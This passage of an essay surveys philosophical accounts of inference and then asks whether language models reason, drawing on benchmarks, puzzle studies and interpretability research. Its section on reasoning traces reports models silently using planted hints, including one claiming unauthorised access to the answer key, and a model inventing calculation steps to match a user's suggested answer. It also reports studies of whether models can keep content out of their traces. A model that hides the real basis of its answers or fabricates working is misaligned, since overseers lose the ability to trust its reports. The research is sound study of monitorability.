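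Both sides are right about different claims. Block's argument refutes the definition of thought as good conversation, but not the weaker claim that Copeland and Moor found in Turing, that good conversation in the actual world is a reliable sign of thought. No real machine could have every reply ready, so one that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than just looking up replies. We would still have to find out whether this was reasoning.

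Newell and Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the "exponential explosion of search". Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might therefore be the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that averts the explosion. This excludes the machine with the list, but Block points out that Dennett thereby concedes his conclusion, since the definition sets a condition on what happens inside. Block also doubts that the condition is right, because our own minds may only put off the explosion long enough to be useful.

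### Three accounts of inference

If reasoning depends on how a thinker gets from one thought to the next, we need to know what makes a single step an inference. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) starts with a man who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet, and this affects which shoes he puts on. The step is quick and takes hardly any effort, but he is aware of the premises and the conclusion, and making the inference seems to be something he does.

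The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a person infers a conclusion only if he takes his premises to support it and draws it because he takes them to support it. Boghossian calls this the Taking Condition. It excludes a man who thinks of the rain and then finds himself thinking that the streets are wet, without regarding the first thought as a reason for the second. Bad inferences can meet the condition too, because people can mistakenly take premises to support a conclusion.

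The definition so far covers only someone who ends up believing the conclusion. Crispin Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, points out that we also infer from suppositions, sometimes to show that they are false. He proposes that the thinker need only accept the conclusion, even if just while the supposition is in force. With that change, the definition also covers the teacher who infers something from the supposition that 391 is prime.

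Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, ask for less of the thinker and more of the thoughts. On their account, a step from one mental representation to another is an inference if it meets three conditions:

- Both representations have a structure of parts, as a sentence does. The natural parts of "Bananas are often yellow" are its words. A picture of a banana has no natural parts in this sense, because we can cut it up anywhere and each piece will still show some of the banana.
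- A rule built into the system leads from representations with the first structure to representations with the second.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

The man's thoughts about the rain have the structure "p" and "if p then q", and his mind is built so that, other things being equal, thoughts like these produce the thought "q". He doesn't have to take the first two thoughts to support the third, or even notice the step. The rule his mind follows has to be logical, meaning that it works whatever the thoughts are about. If someone designed a system that always goes from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet", Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that it follows a rule but doesn't infer, because its rule is only about rain and streets.

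They don't require the logic to be sound. One of their sample rules leads from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", but it would also lead from "This is a fake diamond" to "This is a diamond". Anyone with this rule built in would need a way to catch the exceptions.

Their evidence includes an experiment by Reverberi and others (2012). People saw a statement of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then "p" appeared for a twentieth of a second, between patterns that stopped them from consciously seeing it. This made them readier to respond to "q". Flashing "q" instead didn't make them readier to respond to "p", though it should have if they had merely linked the two ideas. The result suggests that people make some logical steps without awareness, though being readier for a conclusion isn't quite the same as drawing it.

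Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do accept that people can take their premises to support their conclusions. They imagine a logician who argues that the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" is invalid. She keeps making such steps because her mind is built that way, but she isn't disposed to think "p, therefore q". Other people are, and in this richer sense they take their premises to support their conclusions. Unless some part of the logician still takes the premises to support the conclusion despite her theory, it is doubtful whether she infers anything on Boghossian's definition when she makes the step, which seems wrong.

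Cameron Buckner's account of inference is meant for creatures without language. Gottlieb and colleagues report his example of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, because a giraffe can kill with a kick, but these lions have learnt that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. When a lioness sees a giraffe there, she has to interpret an ambiguous sight, since the same animal is deadly on firm ground. She compares the scene with others she has known, judges that it belongs with the safe ones, and attacks. Buckner counts this flexible judgement of similarity as an inference, and she needs no rule of logic to make it. It would still be an inference if she were wrong, for example because the sand was too shallow to stop the giraffe from kicking.

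All three accounts can count the man with the shoes as inferring, but they explain it differently. On Buckner's account, he might judge that this is one of those mornings after rain, without using the statement "If it rained last night, the streets are wet". The accounts disagree about his cat, which heard the rain too and won't go out. If the cat ignores the same sound on evenings when it has seen the garden sprinkler running, it is interpreting the sound flexibly, and Buckner could call this an inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would ask whether the cat's thoughts have sentence-like parts and whether a logical rule connects them. Boghossian would deny that the cat is inferring, because he doubts that animals have the control over their thoughts that he requires. He excludes even the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to draw predators from its nest but stops doing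 so for individuals it has learnt are harmless.

### What the tortoise said

The Taking Condition faces an old problem. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, the author of the Alice books and a logician, published a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Carroll's example was a triangle, but the rain will do just as well. The tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) It rained last night.
- (B) If it rained last night, the streets are wet.

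The conclusion is

- (Z) The streets are wet.

The tortoise says that he accepts A and B but doesn't yet see why he has to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept something else:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The tortoise gladly adds C to his list. He now has three premises, and asks why he has to accept Z on the strength of those. Achilles can only offer

- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

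The tortoise accepts D as well, and so on. Months later, the notebook has more than a thousand premises and they still haven't reached the conclusion. The usual lesson is that a rule of inference can't be one more premise. At some point the tortoise has to move from what he accepts to what follows from it.

Suppose the man with the shoes has to take A and B to support Z. If doing so means holding another belief, that belief looks just like C. To infer Z, he would then need to take A, B and C to support Z, which would be yet another belief, and so on without end, so he would never reach Z.

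Wright presents the difficulty as a dilemma. The man's taking might be general, for instance that any argument of a certain form is good. Then he must recognise that his own argument has that form and make a further inference that it is good. Or the taking might be specific, that these premises support this conclusion. He can make endlessly many new inferences, so he can't already have a taking for each of them, and apparently has to derive it from something more general. Either way, one inference depends on another. Supposing that all this happens unconsciously doesn't help, because a finite brain can't complete an infinite series of steps either.

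Boghossian once thought the problem insoluble, but *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) offers an answer to each half of it. The first half is how we come to take premises to support a conclusion. He says that in basic cases we have a vivid intellectual impression, without inferring it, that if such premises are true, the conclusion must be. The second half is how taking the premises to support the conclusion can lead us to draw it without a further inference. He compares this to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When the ball comes to her left, the intention guides her arm directly, and she doesn't have to reason that the ball is on her left and that she should therefore play a backhand.

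The tennis example is convincing, but it may also undermine the Taking Condition. If a general intention can guide a stroke without any inference, then some movements from one state to another are rational although nobody takes them to be in order. Wright asks why inference shouldn't be a movement like this. He would drop the Taking Condition and say that someone infers a conclusion from premises if he accepts the conclusion for the reason that he accepts the premises. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen for those reasons, and she needn't think of them as reasons. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without knowing what a reason is. Wright admits that he has no account of what it is to act for one reason rather than another, which is most of what we wanted to know. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects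 the condition, because he thinks it can't explain all the knowledge that we ordinarily get by inference.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid the regress more cheaply. On their account the rule isn't something the man represents at all, so it can't turn into an extra premise. It is a fact about how his mind is built. The tortoise's trouble, on this view, is that he has collected a great many premises and has no working rule. (Computers show that this is possible. The Logic Theorist's procedure for replacing letters in a formula wasn't among the theorems it worked with.)

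### A poisoned meal

Boghossian has a good reason for holding that reasoning requires more than one thought causing another. He imagines a depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought causes the second, but the man is only associating the two. He doesn't regard his fun as evidence of suffering, and it would be silly to accuse him of reasoning badly.

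An example from Eric Mandelbaum, quoted by Gottlieb and colleagues, suggests how to tell association from inference. A woman eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish treated with lye, and is violently sick. Afterwards the smell makes her feel ill. Then she learns that someone had poisoned that meal. She knows the fish itself didn't make her sick, but the smell still makes her feel ill.

The link could weaken if she smelled or tasted lutefisk many times without being sick afterwards, which psychologists call extinction. It could also weaken if she repeatedly had lutefisk with something she enjoys, which is called counterconditioning. Telling her about the poison gives her neither kind of experience.

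Suppose she had also concluded from her illness that lutefisk disagrees with her and she had better not order it. The news about the poison removes her reason for this conclusion, and if she is sensible she gives it up at once, without having to eat any lutefisk. For a while she may believe that lutefisk is safe and still feel sick when a waiter brings it.

Nausea isn't a thought, so we also need an example in which one thought leads to another. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give one. Someone who discovered that bananas were really red, and that she had been the victim of an elaborate prank, would stop inferring that a thing was yellow from its being a banana. But the word "banana" might still bring yellow to mind for years. They point out that even a sensible-looking transition can be an association. A man who spends every evening looking forward to his breakfast may start to go from "I'll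 eat a banana tomorrow" to "I'll eat something yellow tomorrow" out of habit. The second thought follows from the first if bananas are yellow, but that is no longer why he has it.

The test has limits. A stubborn person may keep drawing a conclusion after hearing excellent evidence against it, and we wouldn't say that he had never inferred it. Inference and association are also not the only possibilities, since the system that always goes from rain to wet streets would change with neither evidence nor conditioning. And Buckner denies that there is a sharp line between the two, because he regards inference as a refined form of association. His lioness learnt about riverbeds by association, but that doesn't settle how she would respond to new evidence. If she holds back as soon as she sees that the sand is shallow, she is behaving like the woman who hears about the poison. If she stops only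 after several kicks, her behaviour is closer to the extinction of a conditioned response. Gottlieb and colleagues, who use the test to argue that language models at most associate, allow that the line may be blurred.

### A calculator, a program and a child

A pocket calculator that turns "37 + 15" into "52" doesn't infer on any of the three accounts. In the sense that interests Boghossian, an inference gives the thinker a reason for her belief, we can judge it as good or bad reasoning, and we can hold her responsible for it. We don't blame a calculator for its mistakes, though we might blame the manufacturer. Boghossian acknowledges that he has stipulated this sense, so his argument shows that calculators don't do what we hold people responsible for, but not that no machine could.

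A calculator meets only part of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard. Its numerals have parts and it has a built-in rule for combining them, but a rule for adding isn't a rule of logic, and "37 + 15" is neither true nor false. A calculator also fails Buckner's standard, which requires flexibility in unfamiliar situations.

The program that tried to divide 391 by 2, 3 and so on, and stopped at 17, looks more like a reasoner. It is settling a question, and it tries the next number because the last one failed. It also moves from a finding, that 17 leaves no remainder, to an answer, that 391 isn't prime. But this step resembles the one from rain to wet streets, because the instruction behind it covers only remainders and primes.

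A programmer could change that by having the program store the statement "If 17 divides 391, then 391 is not prime", store "17 divides 391" once it had found this, and derive the answer by a rule that works for any statements of the form "if p then q" and "p". Users would notice no difference. The altered program would meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's formal conditions, as parts of the Logic Theorist arguably did, but it would still be an open question whether its symbols were thoughts about numbers, which Searle would deny. It matters whether the programmer writes something as an instruction or as a stored statement because only the stored statement could serve as a premise elsewhere or be given up as false. Cummins pointed out this difference in chess programs.

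Suppose a child judges whether each of ten numbers is prime, gets nine right, and says he was guessing. If he was, he inferred nothing on any account of reasoning. About one in a hundred children who guessed would do at least this well, since 11 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers have nine or ten right. A teacher who tests a large school should therefore expect a few such scores.

But people sometimes say they are guessing when they aren't. Suppose the child has done number puzzles all year, and some numbers look to him as if they break up into factors. If he is comparing them with numbers he has met, and treats 391 differently from 389 as a result, Buckner may well count this as inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would count it only if he was unknowingly applying some general statement about numbers to 391. Boghossian would ask whether he took anything about 391 to support his answer.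 He thinks that this taking can be tacit, like our grasp of the rules for using a phone once we no longer have to think about them, and that children are capable of it early. In one of his examples, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees a girl's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she is behind a different tree, because she wouldn't have left it at her own hiding place. If asked why, that boy could probably point to the bicycle, whereas the child with the numbers may be unable to give any reason.

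We could learn more by telling the child that one of the puzzle books had its answers mixed up. If his judgements about the numbers in that book change at once, he was probably relying on what he had learnt there as a reason. If they change only after weeks of practice with a correct book, association is the better explanation.

### A person and a part of her brain

In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, described seeing as a kind of unconscious inference. But we don't usually say that the person looking has made the inference.

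One reason not to count visual processing as a person's own reasoning is that its result doesn't change with what she knows. In a familiar illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. A woman who measures the lines will believe they are equal, but they will still look unequal. If she had concluded that one was longer, measuring them would have changed her mind. She also can't say which clues her visual system used, or use them for anything else, and nobody would criticise her for how it works.

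An unconscious computation can still be a person's own inference, rather than one that belongs only to a part of her. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe someone so absorbed in Descartes that she doesn't consciously notice the door of her flat opening and closing. A moment later she finds that she believes her flatmate is home. Usually the landlord would be more likely, but she knows he is out of the country. She did not reason consciously, but she used a fact about the landlord that she had learnt elsewhere and could have used for something else. If someone told her he had come back early, she would think again. It therefore makes sense to say that she inferred that her flatmate was home, whereas her visual system's calculation of the distance to her book was not her own inference.

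Boghossian is less willing to count such cases, since he wants inference to be an action. Mark Richard, whom he criticises, thinks that most adult inference happens much as it does in the flatmate case. A man finds that the light won't go on, and it occurs to him that he probably pulled out a wire when he changed the bulb, but he doesn't observe the process that produced this thought. Richard thinks we can still hold him responsible because it is up to him whether to keep the belief, much as a manager is responsible for faulty goods that she didn't make but let through. Boghossian replies that this makes the man responsible for the result and not for the reasoning, and that he has to reason explicitly anyway when he checks the result. Both remarks are fair, but they don't rule out that the man made an inference before he checked. People do ask each other "What made you think of the wire?"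 and expect a reason in reply.

The distinction between a thinker and its parts is harder to apply to a machine, because it may not be obvious what the thinker would be. In Simon's first trial of the Logic Theorist, the parts were people who could think for themselves. He gathered his wife, his children and some students, and gave each a card with the instructions for one component of the program. The person with the card for replacing letters could reason, for example about which letter came next, but didn't need to know what theorem the group was proving. If anything in the room inferred the theorem by following the cards, it was the whole group.

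## Whether language models reason

A teacher who finds "391 = 17 × 23, so it is not prime" in a pupil's exercise book might wonder whether the answer is right, whether anyone could have got it without reasoning, and whether the pupil went through any steps in his head. She might also wonder whether he found the answer the way his working describes, since he could have copied it from a friend and added the working afterwards. We can ask the same questions about a language model, and good evidence on one may be poor evidence on another. A model might solve hard problems by steps that don't appear in its reasoning trace, or write a sensible trace that had no influence on its answer.

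### Problems that nobody had solved

Published problems make poor tests of reasoning, because a model may have been trained on the answers or be able to look them up. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions in papers. The mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems marks one as "open" if he doesn't personally know of a solution, and he had missed those papers.

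FrontierMath avoids this difficulty by using unpublished problems. The research organisation Epoch AI designed the benchmark's hardest set, Tier 4, to resemble research mathematics. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In June 2026, Epoch issued corrections after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of Tier 4 with 43 problems. Scoring depends only on the final answer, so a model can get credit for a correct answer it reached by a bad argument or a lucky guess.

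Proofs are better evidence, because others can check every step. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote most of the material. One result lowers the known limit on how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers must grow with their size. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each of the 372 problems counts as one success, the model succeeded on about one in eleven.

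OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. If so, the model received very little help. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Those would tell us something about its reasoning that its successes can't, such as whether it fails at a particular kind of argument.

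Outsiders have checked only some of the mathematics. Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from what came before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* stresses that the kernel, unlike a language model, is literal and involves no statistics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share of results with Lean proofs at about a third, while Infobae puts it at about 42 per cent of the main results.

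Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the company revised 14 others, and that a representative said it had published about half of the results without full verification. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. Errors alone don't show that the model wasn't reasoning. When the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 papers published by human mathematicians.

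The most famous result of the autumn involved much more human help. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it the next day. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) points out that these checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. They also don't show how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Alpöge had guided it for months, although he wrote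 that near the end it "far outpaced" him.

Lean checks a proof, not the process that produced it. Hao Wang's program also produced correct proofs, but its theorems belonged to a part of logic in which a systematic procedure can settle every question. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for all of number theory, and trying all possible proofs in order of length would take far too long. A model that proves new theorems within hours can't be looking up the proofs, as Block's machine looked up its replies, or trying every possible proof, so it must have some way of selecting promising steps.

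Language models solve problems that people can solve only by reasoning, at least in mathematics. It is less clear how well they do in other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics and programming are unusual in that a computer can check the answers, which helps developers train models on them.

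### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that models don't reason. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat, and no one may be left with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and rearranging blocks.

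"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared models that write out long reasoning before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that don't. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but the written reasoning helped on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

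The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. In a comment that he wrote with Claude and later described as partly a joke, Alex Lawsen replied that the models had run out of space. If a move takes about ten tokens to write down, the solution for thirteen discs takes about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the models' limit of 64,000. When he asked models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, they wrote it correctly. Lawsen also noticed that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution, and the Apple researchers had scored the models as failing on those puzzles.

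Both criticisms are correct, but they don't explain all the failures. A solution for ten discs would need only about 10,000 tokens, and some models were already failing at that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in eleven moves. The short program appears in many textbooks, so a model could have written it from memory.

Another explanation is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will complete all 1,023 moves in about 36 per cent of attempts:

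0.999^1023 ≈ 0.36

With thirteen discs the figure drops to about 0.03 per cent. Accuracy on whole puzzles would collapse even though the model was no worse at any single move. This can't be the full explanation either, since it doesn't account for the shorter traces or the model's failure on a puzzle with eleven moves.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that they would not run out of space for the answer. The models still had trouble at around eight discs. When the researchers used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, models got more than a hundred pairs across. Puzzles that large are easier than their size suggests, because they need a boat that holds at least four, which lets the same few crossings be repeated.

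In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They had several fresh runs of a model vote on each move. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result shows that the models could carry out a plan reliably but doesn't show whether they could make one.

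A person who knew the method would probably also slip somewhere in 1,023 moves. We might think she was careless or bored, but we wouldn't conclude that she can't reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* found limits on how long certain models of early 2025 could keep a procedure going and how well they handled unfamiliar constraints, but it didn't examine what went on inside them.

### From Dallas to Austin

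Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to represent the model's activations as combinations of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear when the text concerns a recognisable topic, such as Texas. They then traced which features caused which others as the model produced a particular word. Because the second network only approximates the model, they tested their findings by altering the features in the model itself.

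One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither. A model could get this right by having learned that "Dallas" and "capital" often occur near "Austin", with no step in between. The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated other features that made the model ready to name a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The model also used a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

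The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople". This is good evidence that the answer depended on the Texas features as an intermediate step. If they had only been active alongside the real cause, replacing them would not have changed the answer.

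The experiment doesn't show what kind of step this was. "Texas" is a concept, not the thought that Dallas is in Texas, just as "Paris" was not an opinion about where George Auriol worked. The process could also be described as two associations in a row. It still had at least some of the structure we expect of an inference, because Texas is associated with many things, including oil and Houston, and the model selected its capital because the prompt specified the capital.

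The same study contains a case that looks more like planning. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit", a word that would rhyme, were already active. Suppressing those features made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". So a model that produces one token at a time can still be guided by a word it has not yet written.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples are also short. Nobody has traced the internal steps of a model through hours of work on a theorem, so we don't know whether those steps resemble the ones a model takes to answer a question about Dallas.

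### Whether the trace reports what happened

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimates the total, putting it in the low nineties. The other works out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number near the estimate that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gave. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school instead, writing that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

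The explanation describes a correct method, but not the one the model used. The model probably learned to explain addition this way from the many explanations in its training data, but it developed its own method of adding during training. It also gave this explanation after the answer, whereas a reasoning trace comes before the answer and so is more likely to influence it.

Even so, a trace can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In another of the study's examples, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and mentioned having got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by five and arrived at 4. (The cosine is not 0.8, whether 23,423 is in degrees or radians.) The study's tracing showed that the model had started from the user's 4 and worked backwards to a cosine that would produce it.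 To a reader of the trace, the steps would look like an ordinary calculation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often traces leave out something important. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once unchanged and once with a planted hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another was a note that someone had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer was A. Others hid the answer in the question's file data or in the code that would mark the response. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned using the hint. They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

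Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. For the note about unauthorised access, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Claude's traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, and they often contained elaborate reasons for the answer.

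People also misreport why they chose something. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the rightmost pair. When asked for their reasons, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position. The result shows that their explanations were a bad guide to this choice, and the hint experiment shows the same about the models' traces. Yet few people would conclude that the shoppers never reason.

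A hint such as "the answer is A" is so simple that a model can use it without writing out any working. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model couldn't use a hint without working something out in writing, the trace nearly always showed it doing so. This is what one would expect if a model uses its context the way a person uses paper. A person can multiply 3 by 4 without writing anything, but to multiply two six-digit numbers most people have to write down the intermediate results, where anyone can see them.

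Research from 2026 suggests that models are also bad at disguising their traces. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues told models to solve problems while following a rule about the trace, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7 per cent of the time in its traces, compared with 61.9 per cent in its final answers. A model that can't easily keep a word out of its trace is less likely to be fabricating the whole trace. But a model can omit a hint without that kind of control, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier findings.

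There is also evidence that a trace can help without making sense. Kaya Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to solve mazes, using traces that recorded the steps of a search. Models trained with each maze paired with the trace from a different maze did about as well, and sometimes better. Perhaps the extra tokens let a model do more computation, whatever the words mean. The finding may not carry over to a larger model writing a proof in English.

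OpenAI published its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who took the paper to describe what Lean had verified would have been mistaken, though a paper isn't a trace of the model's reasoning. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI released only abridged summaries of that reasoning, for ten of the 372 groups, so outsiders can't say much about how the trace led to the proof.

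A trace is therefore most trustworthy when the task is too long for the model to do without one. It is least trustworthy when the model could have got the answer another way, as with the three steps that led to a cosine of 0.8. When a model uses its trace to test a lemma (a smaller result needed for a proof), finds a counterexample and changes the lemma, it would be strange if none of this affected what came next, though only an intervention would prove that it did.

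### Højer's Markov kernels

Some critics deny that any of this is reasoning, because of the kind of process a language model carries out. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, begins by surveying definitions of reasoning, most of which roughly describe it as thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. He complains that researchers now call a model's output "reasoning" because of its format, without asking whether the system that produces it follows any logic.

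He then describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that gives the probability κ(*y* | *x*) of each continuation *y* after a context *x*. The process is "memoryless", in that nothing affects the next token except the present context. Højer states two conditions that the kernel would meet if the model respected logic:

- If we replace the context with one that is logically equivalent, the probabilities should change by no more than a small amount, ε.
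- If *y* follows from *x* by a valid rule, then κ(*y* | *x*) should be at least 1 − δ, where δ is small.

Suppose that after "All ducks swim. This is a duck. So this" a model gives "swims" a probability of 0.97. For this inference, δ is 0.03. If the probability falls to 0.90 when the two premises are swapped, ε is at least 0.07, although the order of the premises makes no logical difference. Højer argues that training only makes a model match the patterns in its data and doesn't enforce either condition. Any logic in the output is an approximate regularity picked up from the data, so the model doesn't reason by these definitions.

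Some evidence supports him. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Across such problems, accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, and even the best models of the time did noticeably worse.

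But people violate invariance too. Højer takes the principle from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people often break it. In their 1981 study, people chose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as letting 400 die, which is the same outcome. Hardly anyone would reason if reasoning required small values of ε and δ on every subject. If it requires them only some of the time, experiments are needed to find out whether a model meets the standard, and Højer had only planned his.

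Describing a language model as a Markov kernel is accurate, but the description is too broad. Any digital computer with limited memory is a Markov process, since its next state depends only on its present one. The Logic Theorist ran on such a computer and explicitly applied rules of logic, so being a Markov process doesn't prevent a system from following logical rules.

The description also leaves out how the model gets from a context to the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible contexts of a thousand tokens, and no model could store a separate row of probabilities for each. It has to calculate them, and it might do so with or without intermediate steps. Two models could have the same kernel even if one got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas and the other got there directly. Højer's formula would be the same for both, but the tracing could show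 the difference.

A low-level description of a system doesn't exclude a higher-level one, but that alone is no reason to think the system reasons, since a thermostat has a low-level description too. To justify the higher-level description, we need evidence that it corresponds to something real in the process, for example that changing the supposed intermediate step changes the answer in the way it should. The experiment with Dallas provides such evidence for one short question.

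Højer's account of training is also incomplete. He says that a model still optimises for the most likely next token given a body of text. As he mentions himself, developers also train models that write long traces by rewarding them for correct answers. This training favours steps that lead to the truth, although it doesn't guarantee that they are valid. His complaint about format still holds. As the invented cosine shows, we can't conclude that a model reasons just because it wrote "therefore".

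### Whether models infer the best explanation

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) focus on abduction, which is inference from an observation to a possible explanation. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it rained, though a neighbour might have left a sprinkler on. Weak abduction only produces a plausible hypothesis. In the strong form, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation, a person compares several hypotheses and accepts the one that would best explain the evidence.

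They argue that a language model has a "stochastic core" and only appears to reason abductively, that is, to infer the likeliest explanation. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then conclude that the battery is more likely. In their view, the model is continuing a pattern rather than comparing causes, because the many explanations of car trouble it was trained on often end by picking the likeliest cause. It produces hypotheses without checking them against the world, and it offers an explanation even when a sensible person would ask for more information.

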